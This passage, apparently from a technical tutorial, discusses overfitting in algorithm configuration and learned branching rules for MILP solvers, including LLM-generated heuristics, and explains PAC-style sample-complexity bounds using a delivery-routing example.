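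Held-out instances protect against none of this if the measurement is faulty. In 2012 the same researchers tuned the solver Glucose for speed and found a setting that seemed to set a new record on industrial formulas, but it triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. They later repeated the experiment with 12 SMAC runs. As long as they trusted the solver's answers, the tuned settings also looked better on the *test* formulas. When they checked the answers and gave faulty settings the worst possible score, the tuned settings got that score on the test formulas. A routing policy that leaves out a customer would likewise produce shorter routes on past and future days, so the company has to check that each route visits every customer before measuring its length.

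### Reading a plot of training cost against test cost

A scatter plot makes over-tuning to instances visible. Each point is one parameter setting, with its average cost on the training instances on the horizontal axis and its average cost on instances kept out of the tuning on the vertical axis. Eggensperger and colleagues plot randomly chosen settings, the solver's default, and the final settings of 16 SMAC runs.

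If the points lie along a rising line, settings that do well on the training instances also do well on the held-out instances, and tuning is worth the effort. When the held-out instances are harder, every point lies above the diagonal, which does no harm as long as the order of the settings is the same. The order matters most at the left edge of the plot, because the search picks its setting from there. Settings that do very badly on the training instances tend to do badly on the held-out instances too, so they can make the whole plot slope upward even when the order among the good settings is close to random.

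Suppose the company's default policy has a cost of 6.0% on training days and 6.4% on held-out days. Tuned setting A lowers these to 4.0% and 4.5%, which is a real improvement because most of the gain carries over to new days. Tuned setting B has the lowest training cost, 3.2%, but its held-out cost is 6.1%, so almost all of its gain disappears on new days.

Eggensperger and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation for three benchmarks. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

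In the first case, SMAC adjusted 75 parameters of Clasp on 484 training formulas from N-Rooks, a set of formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. The 16 runs together showed a large and robust speedup on 351 test formulas, and the correlation between training and test cost was 0.99.

When SMAC tuned Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial formulas, it reduced the running time on the training set but not on the test set. The benchmark's designers kept the hard formulas for testing, so the test instances were new and also came from a different distribution. The correlation between training and test performance was 0.15, computed only over the tuned settings. With 16 points, this value is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the lack of improvement on the test set is firmer evidence than the correlation.

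On LABS the correlation was 0.42 among the best fifth of the random settings. This weakness is not visible in the plot of all the settings, so it is useful to compute the correlation for the good settings separately. The three benchmarks should not be ranked by these correlations, because each describes a different group of settings.

The company can draw this plot with its validation days on the vertical axis and leave the test days untouched.

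### More instances, and altered ones

The most direct way to reduce overfitting is to generate new instances throughout training, as in *RP-DQN*, so that memorising solutions does not help. The policy's average objective value on each new batch, measured before it learns from that batch, is also an unbiased estimate of its expected objective value on instances from the same generator.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*, measured how much the number of generated training instances affects a learned branching rule. The rule was a graph neural network that imitates strong branching. They trained it on 100 instances and on 10,000, and tested it on 32 new instances of each size. The instances came from four families of generated MILPs used in many branching papers: set covering (finding the cheapest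 collection of subsets that covers every element), combinatorial auctions (finding the most valuable set of compatible bids), facility location (choosing which depots to open) and maximum independent set (finding the largest group of vertices in a graph, no two of them joined by an edge).

They also tested AdaSolver, a remedy for cases where no generator exists. A company may release only a few anonymised instances, since a scheduling problem can reveal its production capacity and costs. AdaSolver makes new instances by deleting small parts of the old ones. It represents a MILP as a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. A second neural network chooses which nodes or edges to remove, typically 1% of them. In a staffing problem, a removal might correspond to a worker falling ill or a rule no longer applying.

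The second network looks for changes that hurt the branching rule. In principle, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\tilde p \,:\, W(p,\tilde p)\le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde G \sim \tilde p}\, F(\pi_\theta, \tilde G),$$

where $F$ is the loss of branching rule $\pi_\theta$ on an instance, $p$ is the training distribution, $\tilde p$ is the distribution of altered instances, and $W$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The rule thus prepares for the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$. In practice, the second network receives a reward equal to the increase in loss that its deletions cause, minus a penalty for moving the instance far from the original. An alteration that leaves the problem without any solution earns a reward of minus infinity. A third network then discards altered instances that look too unlike the real ones. Strong branching runs again on every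 altered instance that survives, so the branching rule always learns from correct choices. Most of the extra training time goes into this step, and training takes about twice as long as for the plain network.

The table gives mean solving times in seconds on new instances, with a time limit of 900 seconds. "Double" means twice as many constraints for set covering and twice as many bids for auctions.

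| Training | Set covering, same size | Set covering, double | Auctions, same size | Auctions, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 100 instances | 13.4 | 279 | 3.3 | 40 |
| AdaSolver, 100 instances | 7.4 | 238 | 2.6 | 25 |
| Plain network, 10,000 instances | 9.3 | 96 | 2.2 | 20 |
| AdaSolver, 10,000 instances | 6.3 | 74 | 1.6 | 16 |

Increasing the training set from 100 to 10,000 instances cut the plain network's time by about a third at the training size and by half or more at double that size. When only 100 original instances were available, altered versions of them gave part of this reduction in all but one column of the results, where they cut the time more than the 10,000 originals did.

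It is less clear that the adversary was needed. Liu and colleagues also deleted parts at random, and at the training size random deletion was slightly ahead of the adversary in three of the four families (6.13 seconds against 6.28 for set covering). The random-deletion figures are slightly optimistic, because they report the best of ten deletion rates for each test set. On auctions with three times as many bids as the training instances, random deletion took 465 seconds and the adversary 178. So the variety itself seems to explain most of the improvement on new instances from the training distribution, and the adversary helped only on larger ones. The amount of deletion also matters, since on auctions removing 4% instead of 1% eliminated the gain at both the training size and double that size.

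### Smaller policies

*Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* takes the opposite approach and shrinks the policy until a small training set can pin it down. In it, Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026) predict the strong-branching score of a variable with a weighted sum of its features, their squares and their pairwise products. They fit the weights $\beta$ by the lasso, which minimises

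$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - \beta_0 - X\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

Here $y$ holds the true scores, $X$ holds the features, and the second term penalises the total size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller model, and $\lambda$ was chosen using the prediction error on validation data. The models trained on small samples kept between about 300 and 630 weights, while the graph neural network has 64,000.

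For set covering, the training data came from 30 instances in one version and almost 2,000 in another. On new instances of the training size, the mean solving times were 3.8 and 3.7 seconds. For maximum independent set, 6 instances gave 3.9 seconds and 478 gave 3.8. The differences were just as small for the other two families. They are much smaller than the loss for the plain network in the table above, which became about a third slower when its data shrank a hundredfold, although each version here also needed a validation set. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different machines and sampling schemes.

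The small models were also faster than the neural network overall, but this is weak evidence of overfitting. On small set covering instances, the network built smaller search trees, averaging 137 nodes against 161 for the small models, so it chose better variables. It was slower because each choice took longer to compute.

A model can also be too small. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues limited the set covering model to about 25 weights, it solved small instances almost as fast as before but finished only 59 of 100 large runs, compared with 69 for the unrestricted model. A model without the squares and products finished only 45. A policy that is too simple has a small generalisation gap but performs poorly on both training and test instances.

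Tuning the settings of the training procedure can also lead to overfitting. In *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025) trained a branching rule by trial and error, with a reward that combines tree size and other measures of progress. To avoid over-tuning, they fixed the reward weights beforehand and left them out of the search over training settings. On held-out benchmarks, their rule built smaller trees than earlier learned rules on 72% of instances, but it performed worse than the best hand-designed rule.

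### Showing the designer which instances fail

A policy with a good average result can still do very badly on a rare kind of instance. Fixing that failure would improve the average only slightly, so the search is unlikely to do it, and a random sample may not contain any such instances. One can instead look for the failures and show them to the person or language model designing the method.

Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, did this for traffic engineering, which means routing data demands through a network with limited capacity. They started from a heuristic that Microsoft had deployed, which sends each small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large demands optimally. This heuristic fails when a few large demands share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small ones have already taken the capacity.

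Robusta, a system by Karimi and colleagues, builds on FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them on random samples. Robusta first uses an analysis tool to search for inputs on which the heuristic is furthest from the optimum, and groups these inputs into regions. To explain the gap, it then compares what the heuristic and the optimal solution did on the same inputs. A language model turns the comparison into suggestions, such as serving large demands first, and another call to the model writes new code that follows them. In a single-step test, the suggestions worked better than putting the failing inputs and the explanations directly into the prompt. Karimi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the prompt, since language models do worse on long ones.

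The evaluation used 1,500 held-out samples of a network with 20 nodes and 30 links. The worst shortfall of FunSearch's heuristic was 14% of the original heuristic's worst shortfall, and Robusta's was 0.5%. The average shortfalls were 2.07% for FunSearch and 0.01% for Robusta, with about the same running time. The improvement is large, but it combines the effects of three changes. Robusta shows the model inputs on which a heuristic fails, gives it suggestions, and writes a separate heuristic for each of five regions, so some of the gain comes from having a set of heuristics.

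The analysis tool needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, which is a limitation for any similar scheme. Karimi and colleagues had a model only of the original heuristic, so they found its failing inputs once and reused them for every later program. A new program may have weaknesses that those inputs don't reveal, so the 0.5% is the worst case among the samples and isn't guaranteed beyond them.

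The delivery company's engineers can likewise list the 20 training days with the largest excess and look for what those days have in common. If the policy does badly whenever customers lie on both sides of the river, the engineers can add a feature for that. Adding an exception for each of the 20 days would instead start to rebuild the table. The days must come from the training set, because a validation day that has guided a repair is no longer a fair test of that repair.

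### LLM4Branch, or eight training instances

*LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a small training set with a tight limit on the policy. The policy is a short Python function, written by a language model, that scores each variable on which the solver could branch. The solver then branches on the variable with the highest score. The language model can choose from 91 features of the variable, such as its fractional part, the number of constraints it appears in, and how much past branching on it improved the bound, but the prompt allows at most ten.

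The search starts from a function that chooses at random and runs for 200 rounds. In each round:

1. The model receives an earlier program, its score and several other programs, and writes a new one with adjustable coefficients.
2. The solver SCIP runs the new program on four training instances. If its tree on any of them has more than 125% as many nodes as that of SCIP's default rule, the search drops the program.
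3. An optimiser tries 50 sets of coefficients on the same four instances and keeps the set with the smallest average tree.
4. SCIP runs the result on all eight training instances, and the search stores the program with its score.

The search returns the program with the best score on the eight instances. It has no separate validation set, though the four instances not used to fit the coefficients serve that purpose to a small extent. The optimiser may have scored up to 10,000 settings on the four instances used for fitting, so the winning setting is likely to owe a lot to luck.

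The held-out results do not appear to be due to chance. Hou and colleagues tested each program on 80 new instances from the same generator as the training instances. The table compares the programs' mean solving times in seconds with those of SCIP's default rule and a small neural network, which used the same 91 features and learned from 10,000 instances.

| Family | SCIP default | Neural network, 10,000 instances | LLM4Branch, 8 instances |
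|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 5.67 | 3.45 | 3.21 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 2.05 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Facility location | 42.07 | 31.36 | 30.07 |
| Maximum independent set | 24.48 | 16.56 | 10.91 |

The programs also did better than the default rule on two harder benchmarks that did not come from these generators, one on placing items evenly in containers and the other on verifying neural networks. Searches with four different language models gave similar results, between 3.21 and 3.55 seconds on set covering, so the good score does not depend on one lucky run.

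Why might eight instances be enough? One reason is that each program has very little to fit. This is the whole of the rule for maximum independent set, with rounded coefficients:

$$\text{score} = 1.08\,c + 0.24\,r + 1.22 \cdot 4f(1-f) + 0.95\,k.$$

Here $c$ is the variable's objective coefficient, $r$ is its reduced cost (a measure of how the objective responds to a change in the variable), $f$ is its fractional part, and $k$ is the number of constraints that contain it. The third term is largest when $f$ is one half. The formula has four coefficients, but the first has no effect on the choice because every vertex counts the same in this problem, which makes $c$ equal for all variables. Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant does not change the choice either, so the optimiser only has to tune two ratios between the other three coefficients. In the auction program, the optimiser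 set two of the six coefficients to zero.

The number of coefficients understates the flexibility of the search, which also chose the form of the rule from a great many short programs. The language model's prior knowledge probably did much to limit overfitting. The term $4f(1-f)$ favours variables near one half, as human designers have long done, and most of the programs rely on past bound improvements, as hand-written rules do. The search therefore only needed the eight instances to choose among rules that were already sensible. When Hou and colleagues removed the descriptions of the features from the prompt, the solving time on independent set rose from 10.9 to 17.0 seconds. Without the coefficient optimiser it rose to 28.1 seconds. The generated families have been public for years, so a language model may have read what works on them. A company with an unusual private problem can expect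 less help from the model's prior knowledge.

The training instances of a family are also very alike, because they come from one generator with the same size settings, so eight of them represent the rest fairly well. The programs adapt closely to the family they were trained on. Hou and colleagues ran each program on the other three families, and it was faster than SCIP's default rule in 6 of the 12 combinations. The facility location program took nearly three times as long as the default on independent set. They suggest that the programs transfer because they are compact. This remains a conjecture, because their ablation experiments vary the objective, the prompt, the coefficient optimiser and the language model, but not the ten-feature limit or the number of training instances.

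A program can score well on test instances and still be overfitted, because the same search on 100 training instances might have found a better one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a program could exploit shortcuts on small, easy instances, and they propose a penalty on code length. They also suggest making the solver branch at random about 10% of the time during training, which would expose each program to more varied search states without new instances.

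### MILP-Evo, or ten instances and a freer search

*MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng et al., 2026) searches for solver code in a similar way but with fewer restrictions. Each candidate program contains a branching rule and a rule for selecting cutting planes, and can use any information available through SCIP's Python interface. A language model rewrites, combines and repairs the programs over 400 rounds. Each program's score is its mean running time on a small batch of training instances, or infinity if it does not solve all of them to optimality.

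For each of the same four families, a generator produced 1,000 training instances and 200 validation instances, all at the "Easy" size. The published configuration for independent set, which is the template for the others, limits the search to ten instances and sets SCIP's random seed to 0. After the search, Nie and colleagues export the program with the best score, so here too they select the program on the training instances. They then test it unchanged on 50 held-out instances at each of three sizes.

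Two of these choices create the same risks seen with Saps and in the cloud experiment. With a single seed, a program can score well because of how SCIP happens to behave under that seed. Running time also varies with the machine and its load, so some programs will score well by chance. Hou and colleagues used the number of nodes as the cost during the search because it does not depend on hardware, but a rule that builds small trees slowly can then score too well.

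Both papers include the same hand-designed rule, reliability pseudocost branching, which tests a variable by strong branching until there is enough history to estimate the effect of branching on it. Dividing each program's mean solving time by that rule's gives a rough common scale, where a value below 1 means the program was faster than the rule.

| Family | LLM4Branch, Easy | LLM4Branch, Hard | MILP-Evo, Easy | MILP-Evo, Hard |
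|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| Facility location | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Maximum independent set | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

At the training size, both methods match or beat the hand-designed rule on held-out instances in every family, so neither has badly overfitted its few training instances. MILP-Evo's gains on independent set are very large at every size, but in the other three families they turn into losses on the Hard instances. This drop is steeper than LLM4Branch's for auctions and facility location, but not for set covering. A freer search that had adapted to the training size could cause such a drop, but the comparison is weak evidence of this. The papers used different versions of SCIP, different kinds of average and different sizes for the Easy independent set instances, and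 MILP-Evo also changes the choice of cutting planes. Nie and colleagues describe the transfer across sizes as uneven.

The published program for independent set also depends on how the variables are numbered, which no test on the same generator can detect. Its branching rule prefers the variable that the most constraints prevent from increasing, roughly the vertex with the most neighbours. LLM4Branch's formula also rewards variables that appear in many constraints, and it is a good sign that this idea reflects the problem when two separate searches find it. The program breaks ties by choosing the variable with the larger objective coefficient, then the one with the lowest number in the solver's list, and finally the one whose value is closest to one half. All the objective coefficients are equal in this problem and no two variables share a number, so the numbering decides every tie and the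 last step never takes effect.

The vertex numbers may indicate which vertices are well connected. The generator adds vertices one at a time and prefers to attach each new one to vertices that already have many neighbours, so the earliest vertices tend to have the most connections. If the solver lists vertices in that order, the tie-break favours the early ones for a reason that exists only in generated graphs. The 50 test instances have the same pattern, so the program would score better on them by using it. Rerunning the program on training or validation graphs with shuffled vertex numbers would show within a few minutes whether it relies on the numbering, because shuffling doesn't change the problems.

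## How many training instances are enough

The searches described so far used between eight and 10,000 training instances, and only the results on new instances showed whether that was enough. Statistical learning theory gives a way to calculate a sufficient number before training. The calculated number is usually much too high to use in practice, but the formulas show what it depends on.

### A finite list of candidates

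Suppose the delivery company's engineers write down $M$ candidate policies before seeing any training day. Every cost lies between 0 and 1, and the $N$ training days are independent draws from the instance distribution. Let $C(a)$ be the expected cost of candidate $a$ and $\hat C(a)$ its training cost.

For one candidate, the training cost is an average of $N$ independent numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expectation:

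$$\Pr\big(|\hat C(a) - C(a)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $M$ candidates strays this far is at most the sum of the $M$ separate probabilities. This step is the *union bound*, and it gives $2Me^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

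With probability at least $1-\delta$, the training cost of every candidate, including the one with the lowest training cost, is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected cost.

For $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 10.6. The bound is about 0.23 for 100 days and 0.094 for 600 days, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 53,000 days. To apply the bound to excess length, the company has to cap the excess, for example by counting any route more than 20% too long as exactly 20% too long. Dividing the capped percentage by 20 gives a value between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.094 means 1.9 percentage points. The table gives the bound in percentage points for other cases with $\delta = 0.05$.

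| Candidates | 100 days | 600 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Using four times as many days halves the bound. The number of candidates matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. With 600 days, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the bound only from 1.9 to 2.4 points.

The bound also limits how much worse the chosen candidate $\hat a$ can be than the best one on the list, $a^*$. The expected cost of $\hat a$ is at most $\hat C(\hat a) + \varepsilon$. Since $\hat a$ has the lowest training cost, this is at most $\hat C(a^*) + \varepsilon$, which is at most $C(a^*) + 2\varepsilon$. With 600 days and 1,000 candidates, the expected cost of the candidate chosen by empirical risk minimisation is therefore at most 3.8 points above that of the best candidate.

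The derivation needs a list of candidate settings that does not depend on the training days, and few searches use such a list. A tuning program chooses each new setting based on the scores so far, so $M$ has to count every setting it could have tried. A formula with ten 32-bit coefficients has $2^{320}$ possible settings, which gives a bound of 8.7 points for 600 days. A network with 64,000 32-bit weights would need about 80 million days to bring the bound back to 1.9 points.

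### Continuous parameters

Counting bits is a crude way to treat a real-valued parameter, since most tiny changes to its value have no effect. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, formulated the problem in the way most later theory does. They allow the class of algorithms to be infinite and assume that every cost lies between 0 and some maximum $H$. A procedure *learns* the class to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ if, whatever the distribution, it returns an algorithm within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

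One motivating case for the theory was the 2016 American auction of television spectrum. A greedy heuristic decided the order in which stations dropped out of the auction and kept their licences, favouring stations with a high value and little interference with others. These two criteria can be combined in many ways, and the designers justified their choice by trial and error on synthetic instances. The theory lets us ask how many synthetic instances this tuning needs.

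The number of training instances needed depends on the *pseudo-dimension* of the class, which measures how freely its algorithms can do well on some instances and badly on others. The class *shatters* a set of instances if we can choose a threshold cost for each instance so that, for every subset, some algorithm in the class has a cost above the threshold on exactly the instances in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

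Suppose a routing rule has one parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and its cost on each day is either low or high. On Monday the cost is high for $\rho$ above 0.3, and on Tuesday for $\rho$ above 0.7. As $\rho$ rises, the pair of costs goes from low–low to high–low to high–high. No value of $\rho$ gives a low cost on Monday and a high cost on Tuesday, so the rule does not shatter these two days. If the cost is instead high on Monday for $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and on Tuesday for $\rho$ between 0.4 and 0.8, all four combinations occur and the rule shatters the two days. It cannot shatter three such days. Each day's cost changes at two values of $\rho$, so three days have at most six changes, which divide the range into at most seven intervals, too few for the eight possible combinations.

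Gupta and Roughgarden use a standard theorem: for a class with pseudo-dimension $d$, a sample of

$$N \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

instances is enough for every algorithm's training cost to be within $\varepsilon$ of its expected cost, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. A finite class of $M$ algorithms has a pseudo-dimension of at most $\log_2 M$, so this has the same shape as the bound for a list.

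The number of instances needed for a guarantee grows with the square of the maximum cost $H$. With a time limit of 300 seconds, capped running time is at most 300 seconds but PAR10 can reach 3,000, so guaranteeing the same error in seconds takes 100 times as many instances under PAR10. A method can also limit its cost by design. *CASP* (2026), which studies learned thresholds for discarding options during a search, uses a verifier and a fallback method to keep the loss below a constant. Without the fallback, the class has the same pseudo-dimension but its loss has no upper limit, so the standard theorem no longer applies.

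### Why the cost moves in steps

A solver's cost usually stays exactly the same when a parameter changes a little, and then jumps, whereas the prediction in ordinary regression changes a little with each small change to a weight. The knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag, shows why. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, 2020) analyses a greedy rule that scores an item of value $v$ and size $s$ as $v/s^\rho$ and packs items in decreasing order of score, skipping any that no longer fit. With $\rho = 0$ it takes the most valuable items first, and with $\rho = 1$ those with the most value per unit of size.

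Suppose the bag holds 10 units and there are three items:

- A has value 12 and size 10.
- B has value 8 and size 5.
- C has value 6 and size 5.

For small $\rho$, A comes first and fills the bag, for a total value of 12. The scores of A and B are equal when $12/10^\rho = 8/5^\rho$, that is, at $\rho = \log 1.5/\log 2 \approx 0.585$. Above that value B goes in first, leaving room for C but not A, so the total is 14. A and C swap places at $\rho = 1$, but the total stays at 14 because A doesn't fit once B is in the bag.

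Two items can swap places at most once, so an instance with $n$ items has at most $n(n-1)/2$ values of $\rho$ at which anything can change. Balcan's proof counts intervals, as in the example with the days. If each instance has at most $K$ pieces, $m$ instances together divide the values of $\rho$ into at most $(K-1)m + 1$ intervals, within which no instance's outcome changes. Shattering the $m$ instances takes $2^m$ different outcomes, so $2^m$ can't exceed the number of intervals. With 100 items there are at most 4,950 swaps per instance, and the largest $m$ that satisfies this condition is 16. The pseudo-dimension of this infinite family is therefore at most 16, and it grows at most logarithmically with the number of items.

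*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version. For each instance, one counts the boundaries that divide the parameter space into regions, and checks that the cost behaves simply inside each region. With $d$ parameters, $k$ flat boundaries per instance, and a cost that is constant or linear within each region, the pseudo-dimension is of order $d\ln(dk)$. For five parameters and a million boundaries, this is only about 77. The guarantee holds however the engineers tune the parameters, by program or by hand, and Balcan and colleagues prove that their general theorem is tight up to logarithmic factors. They also note that adding one unrelated algorithm to the class does not increase the bound, so the company could include its current routing method among the candidates.

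### Branching rules

The same reasoning applies to branch and bound. A common rule estimates how much the bound would improve in each of the two subproblems created by branching on a variable. The variable's score is a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight $\mu$ on the smaller improvement and $1-\mu$ on the larger. Researchers have recommended $\mu$ = 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1 at different times. The solver SCIP uses 5/6, which did best in a comparison of five values.

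Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018) show in *Learning to Branch* that the search tree changes only at values of $\mu$ where two variables swap places in the ranking at some node. Between those values, the solver builds the same tree. For scores that depend only on the path from the root to the current node, there are at most $2^{n(n-1)/2}n^n$ such intervals of $\mu$ for an instance with $n$ binary variables. For 100 variables this number has about 1,700 digits, but the pseudo-dimension is bounded by roughly its base-2 logarithm, about 5,600. The sufficient number of training instances therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

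Balcan and colleagues also prove that trying a fixed grid of values can fail badly. They build instances from two separate parts, one small and one large, neither of which has a solution. The solver can stop once it has shown that either part has no solution, and $\mu$ decides which part it works on first. In one kind of instance the solver starts with the small part only if $\mu$ is above some number $a$, and in another only if $\mu$ is below a slightly larger number $b$. If both kinds are equally common and no grid point lies between $a$ and $b$, the expected tree is exponentially large at every grid point, while any value between $a$ and $b$ solves all instances with a tiny tree. Such instances are unlikely in practice, but they show that no fixed grid, however fine, is always safe. The learning algorithm in the same paper avoids the problem by working out the intervals from the training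 instances.

A worst-case bound can require far more training instances than a bound that reflects typical instances. In *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020) tuned a single weight between two of CPLEX's branching scores on generated combinatorial auctions, with the tree size capped and divided by the cap. The worst-case bound needs about 70 million training instances to guarantee a generalisation gap of at most 0.1. In practice, the tree size on an instance, as a function of this weight, usually had at most 1,600 steps, and a function with far fewer steps approximated it closely. A bound based on these simpler functions needs about 100,000 instances, 700 times fewer. On two other auction setups, the reductions were 500-fold and 250-fold. Estimating how well the simpler functions fit took another 6,000 instances.

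The simple function has to be close to the true one at *every* parameter value, not just on average, because tuning searches for unusually good values and will find any narrow spike that the average hides. Balcan and colleagues prove that a small area between the two cost curves is not enough. Their example is a family with one parameter $r$, limited to a short range, whose cost on instance $x$ is $\tfrac12(1+\cos(rx))$. The area between this cost and a constant one half can be as small as one likes, yet for every sample size there are instances on which the family can fit any pattern of random noise. A family with few parameters can therefore still need many training instances.

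### Neural branching and cutting policies

The weights of a neural network can also vary continuously while changing a solver's behaviour only in steps. Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, consider solvers in which networks score the options for the next subproblem, the cutting planes and the branching variable. They assume ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed input, the space of weights divides into regions, and within each region the network's output is a polynomial in the weights. The difference between two options' scores is then also a polynomial, and the choice between them changes only where this difference crosses zero. The solver therefore makes the same decisions and builds the same tree as long as a change in the weights does not cross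 a region's boundary or a point where two scores are equal.

For one network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, choosing among at most $R$ options in each of at most $T$ rounds of the search, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order

$$LW\,(T\ln R + \ln U),$$

where $U$ is the number of hidden units. The bound assumes independent instances, fixed input features and a limit on the number of rounds. With 64,000 weights, three layers, 1,000 rounds and 100 options, the formula gives about 900 million. A gap of 0.1 of the maximum cost would then need about 90 billion instances, times an unspecified constant. The learned branching rules of the previous section used at most 10,000.

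A more useful result covers a network that selects cutting planes only before branching starts, while fixed rules make all other decisions. The number of rounds $T$ in the bound is then the total number of cuts the network may pick. If $T$ is 50 instead of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of about 20, however large the tree grows. Cheng and Basu also give a version of the bound that counts only the options that came up on the training instances, which can be far fewer than in the worst case.

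Such bounds compare a policy's training performance with its expected performance, so they don't guarantee that either is good. This matters for rules that imitate strong branching. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) construct instances with $n$ variables on which strong branching needs at most $2n+1$ nodes, but a policy whose scores differ from those of strong branching by an arbitrarily small amount at every node needs at least $2^{n+1}-1$. For 20 variables, that is 41 nodes against about two million. More training data would not remove this difference in tree size, since the policy already imitates strong branching almost perfectly. These instances are also worst cases, and learned rules often do well on instances with a common structure.

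### Guarantees for a distribution over policies

All the bounds so far cover every candidate equally, including thousands that nobody would pick. *PAC-Bayes* bounds let the engineers favour some candidates beforehand. Before seeing the data, they choose a probability distribution $\pi$ over policies, called the *prior*. After training they report another distribution $q$, called the *posterior*, which puts its weight on policies that did well. A standard form of the bound for costs between 0 and 1 is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $q$ at once,

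$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\,C(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\,\hat C(a) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. If the prior is uniform over 1,000 candidates and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$ and the bound for the company's 600 days is 2.1 points, slightly worse than the finite-list bound. If the posterior is uniform over the 100 best candidates, the divergence is $\ln 10 = 2.3$ and the bound is 1.8 points. The guarantee then applies to a policy drawn at random from those 100, not to any particular one.

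Ochs and Sucker, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, apply this approach to learned optimisers that improve a solution step by step, such as a trained variant of gradient descent. They choose the posterior by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound, and use data to build a better prior. The instances used for the prior generally cannot also count towards $N$ in a bound of the form above. They treat the optimiser's whole path on a random problem as the random object, so the cost can be the number of steps to reach a target, the error after a fixed number of steps, or the factor by which the error shrinks.

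One of their simple examples is minimising $\tfrac{p}{2}x^2 - x$ for a random $p$. A gradient step of size $h$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1 - hp|$, so a step of 0.3 cuts the distance to 40% of its previous value when $p = 2$ but increases it when $p = 8$. How well a step size works therefore depends on the distribution of $p$. The guarantee requires a performance measure with an upper limit, so a count of steps must be capped. Their experiments include image restoration and neural network training, but no discrete problems such as routing.

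Aubin-Frankowski, De Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, deal with discrete problems by randomising the decision. In one example, a company assigns vehicles to sequences of tasks, and a late task delays the ones after it. A model with weights $w$ scores each pair of tasks that one vehicle could do in a row, and a fast conventional algorithm finds the assignment with the best total score. The true cost of the delays is a step function of $w$, so gradients are useless for training. Adding random noise of size $\lambda$ to the scores and averaging the cost over that noise makes it smooth.

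The loss compared with the best policy in the class then has three parts:

- The noise itself makes decisions worse, by an amount proportional to $\lambda$ if a small perturbation rarely changes the chosen solution.
- The error from having only $N$ instances is of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt N)$, so more noise makes generalisation easier.
- The training procedure may fail to find the best weights.

The first two terms balance when $\lambda$ is proportional to $N^{-1/4}$, and their sum then also falls like $N^{-1/4}$. Halving this part of the error takes 16 times as many instances, compared with four times for a finite list. The bound assumes that the cost has an upper limit and that the algorithm solves the scoring problem exactly. For the third term, the theory relies on a specialised global optimisation method. Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues recommend ordinary stochastic gradient descent in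 practice, so that part of the guarantee does not cover what most people would run.

### Why the bounds are loose

Practitioners' rules of thumb require far fewer instances. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* suggests that about 50 instances may be enough to tune a solver on a homogeneous set, while a fairly mixed set needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. With 50 instances and 1,000 candidates, the bound for a finite list would be 6.5 points for the company, larger than most of the differences it cares about. With the eight instances of *LLM4Branch*, the bound would be almost half the range of the cost, even for a single rule fixed in advance.

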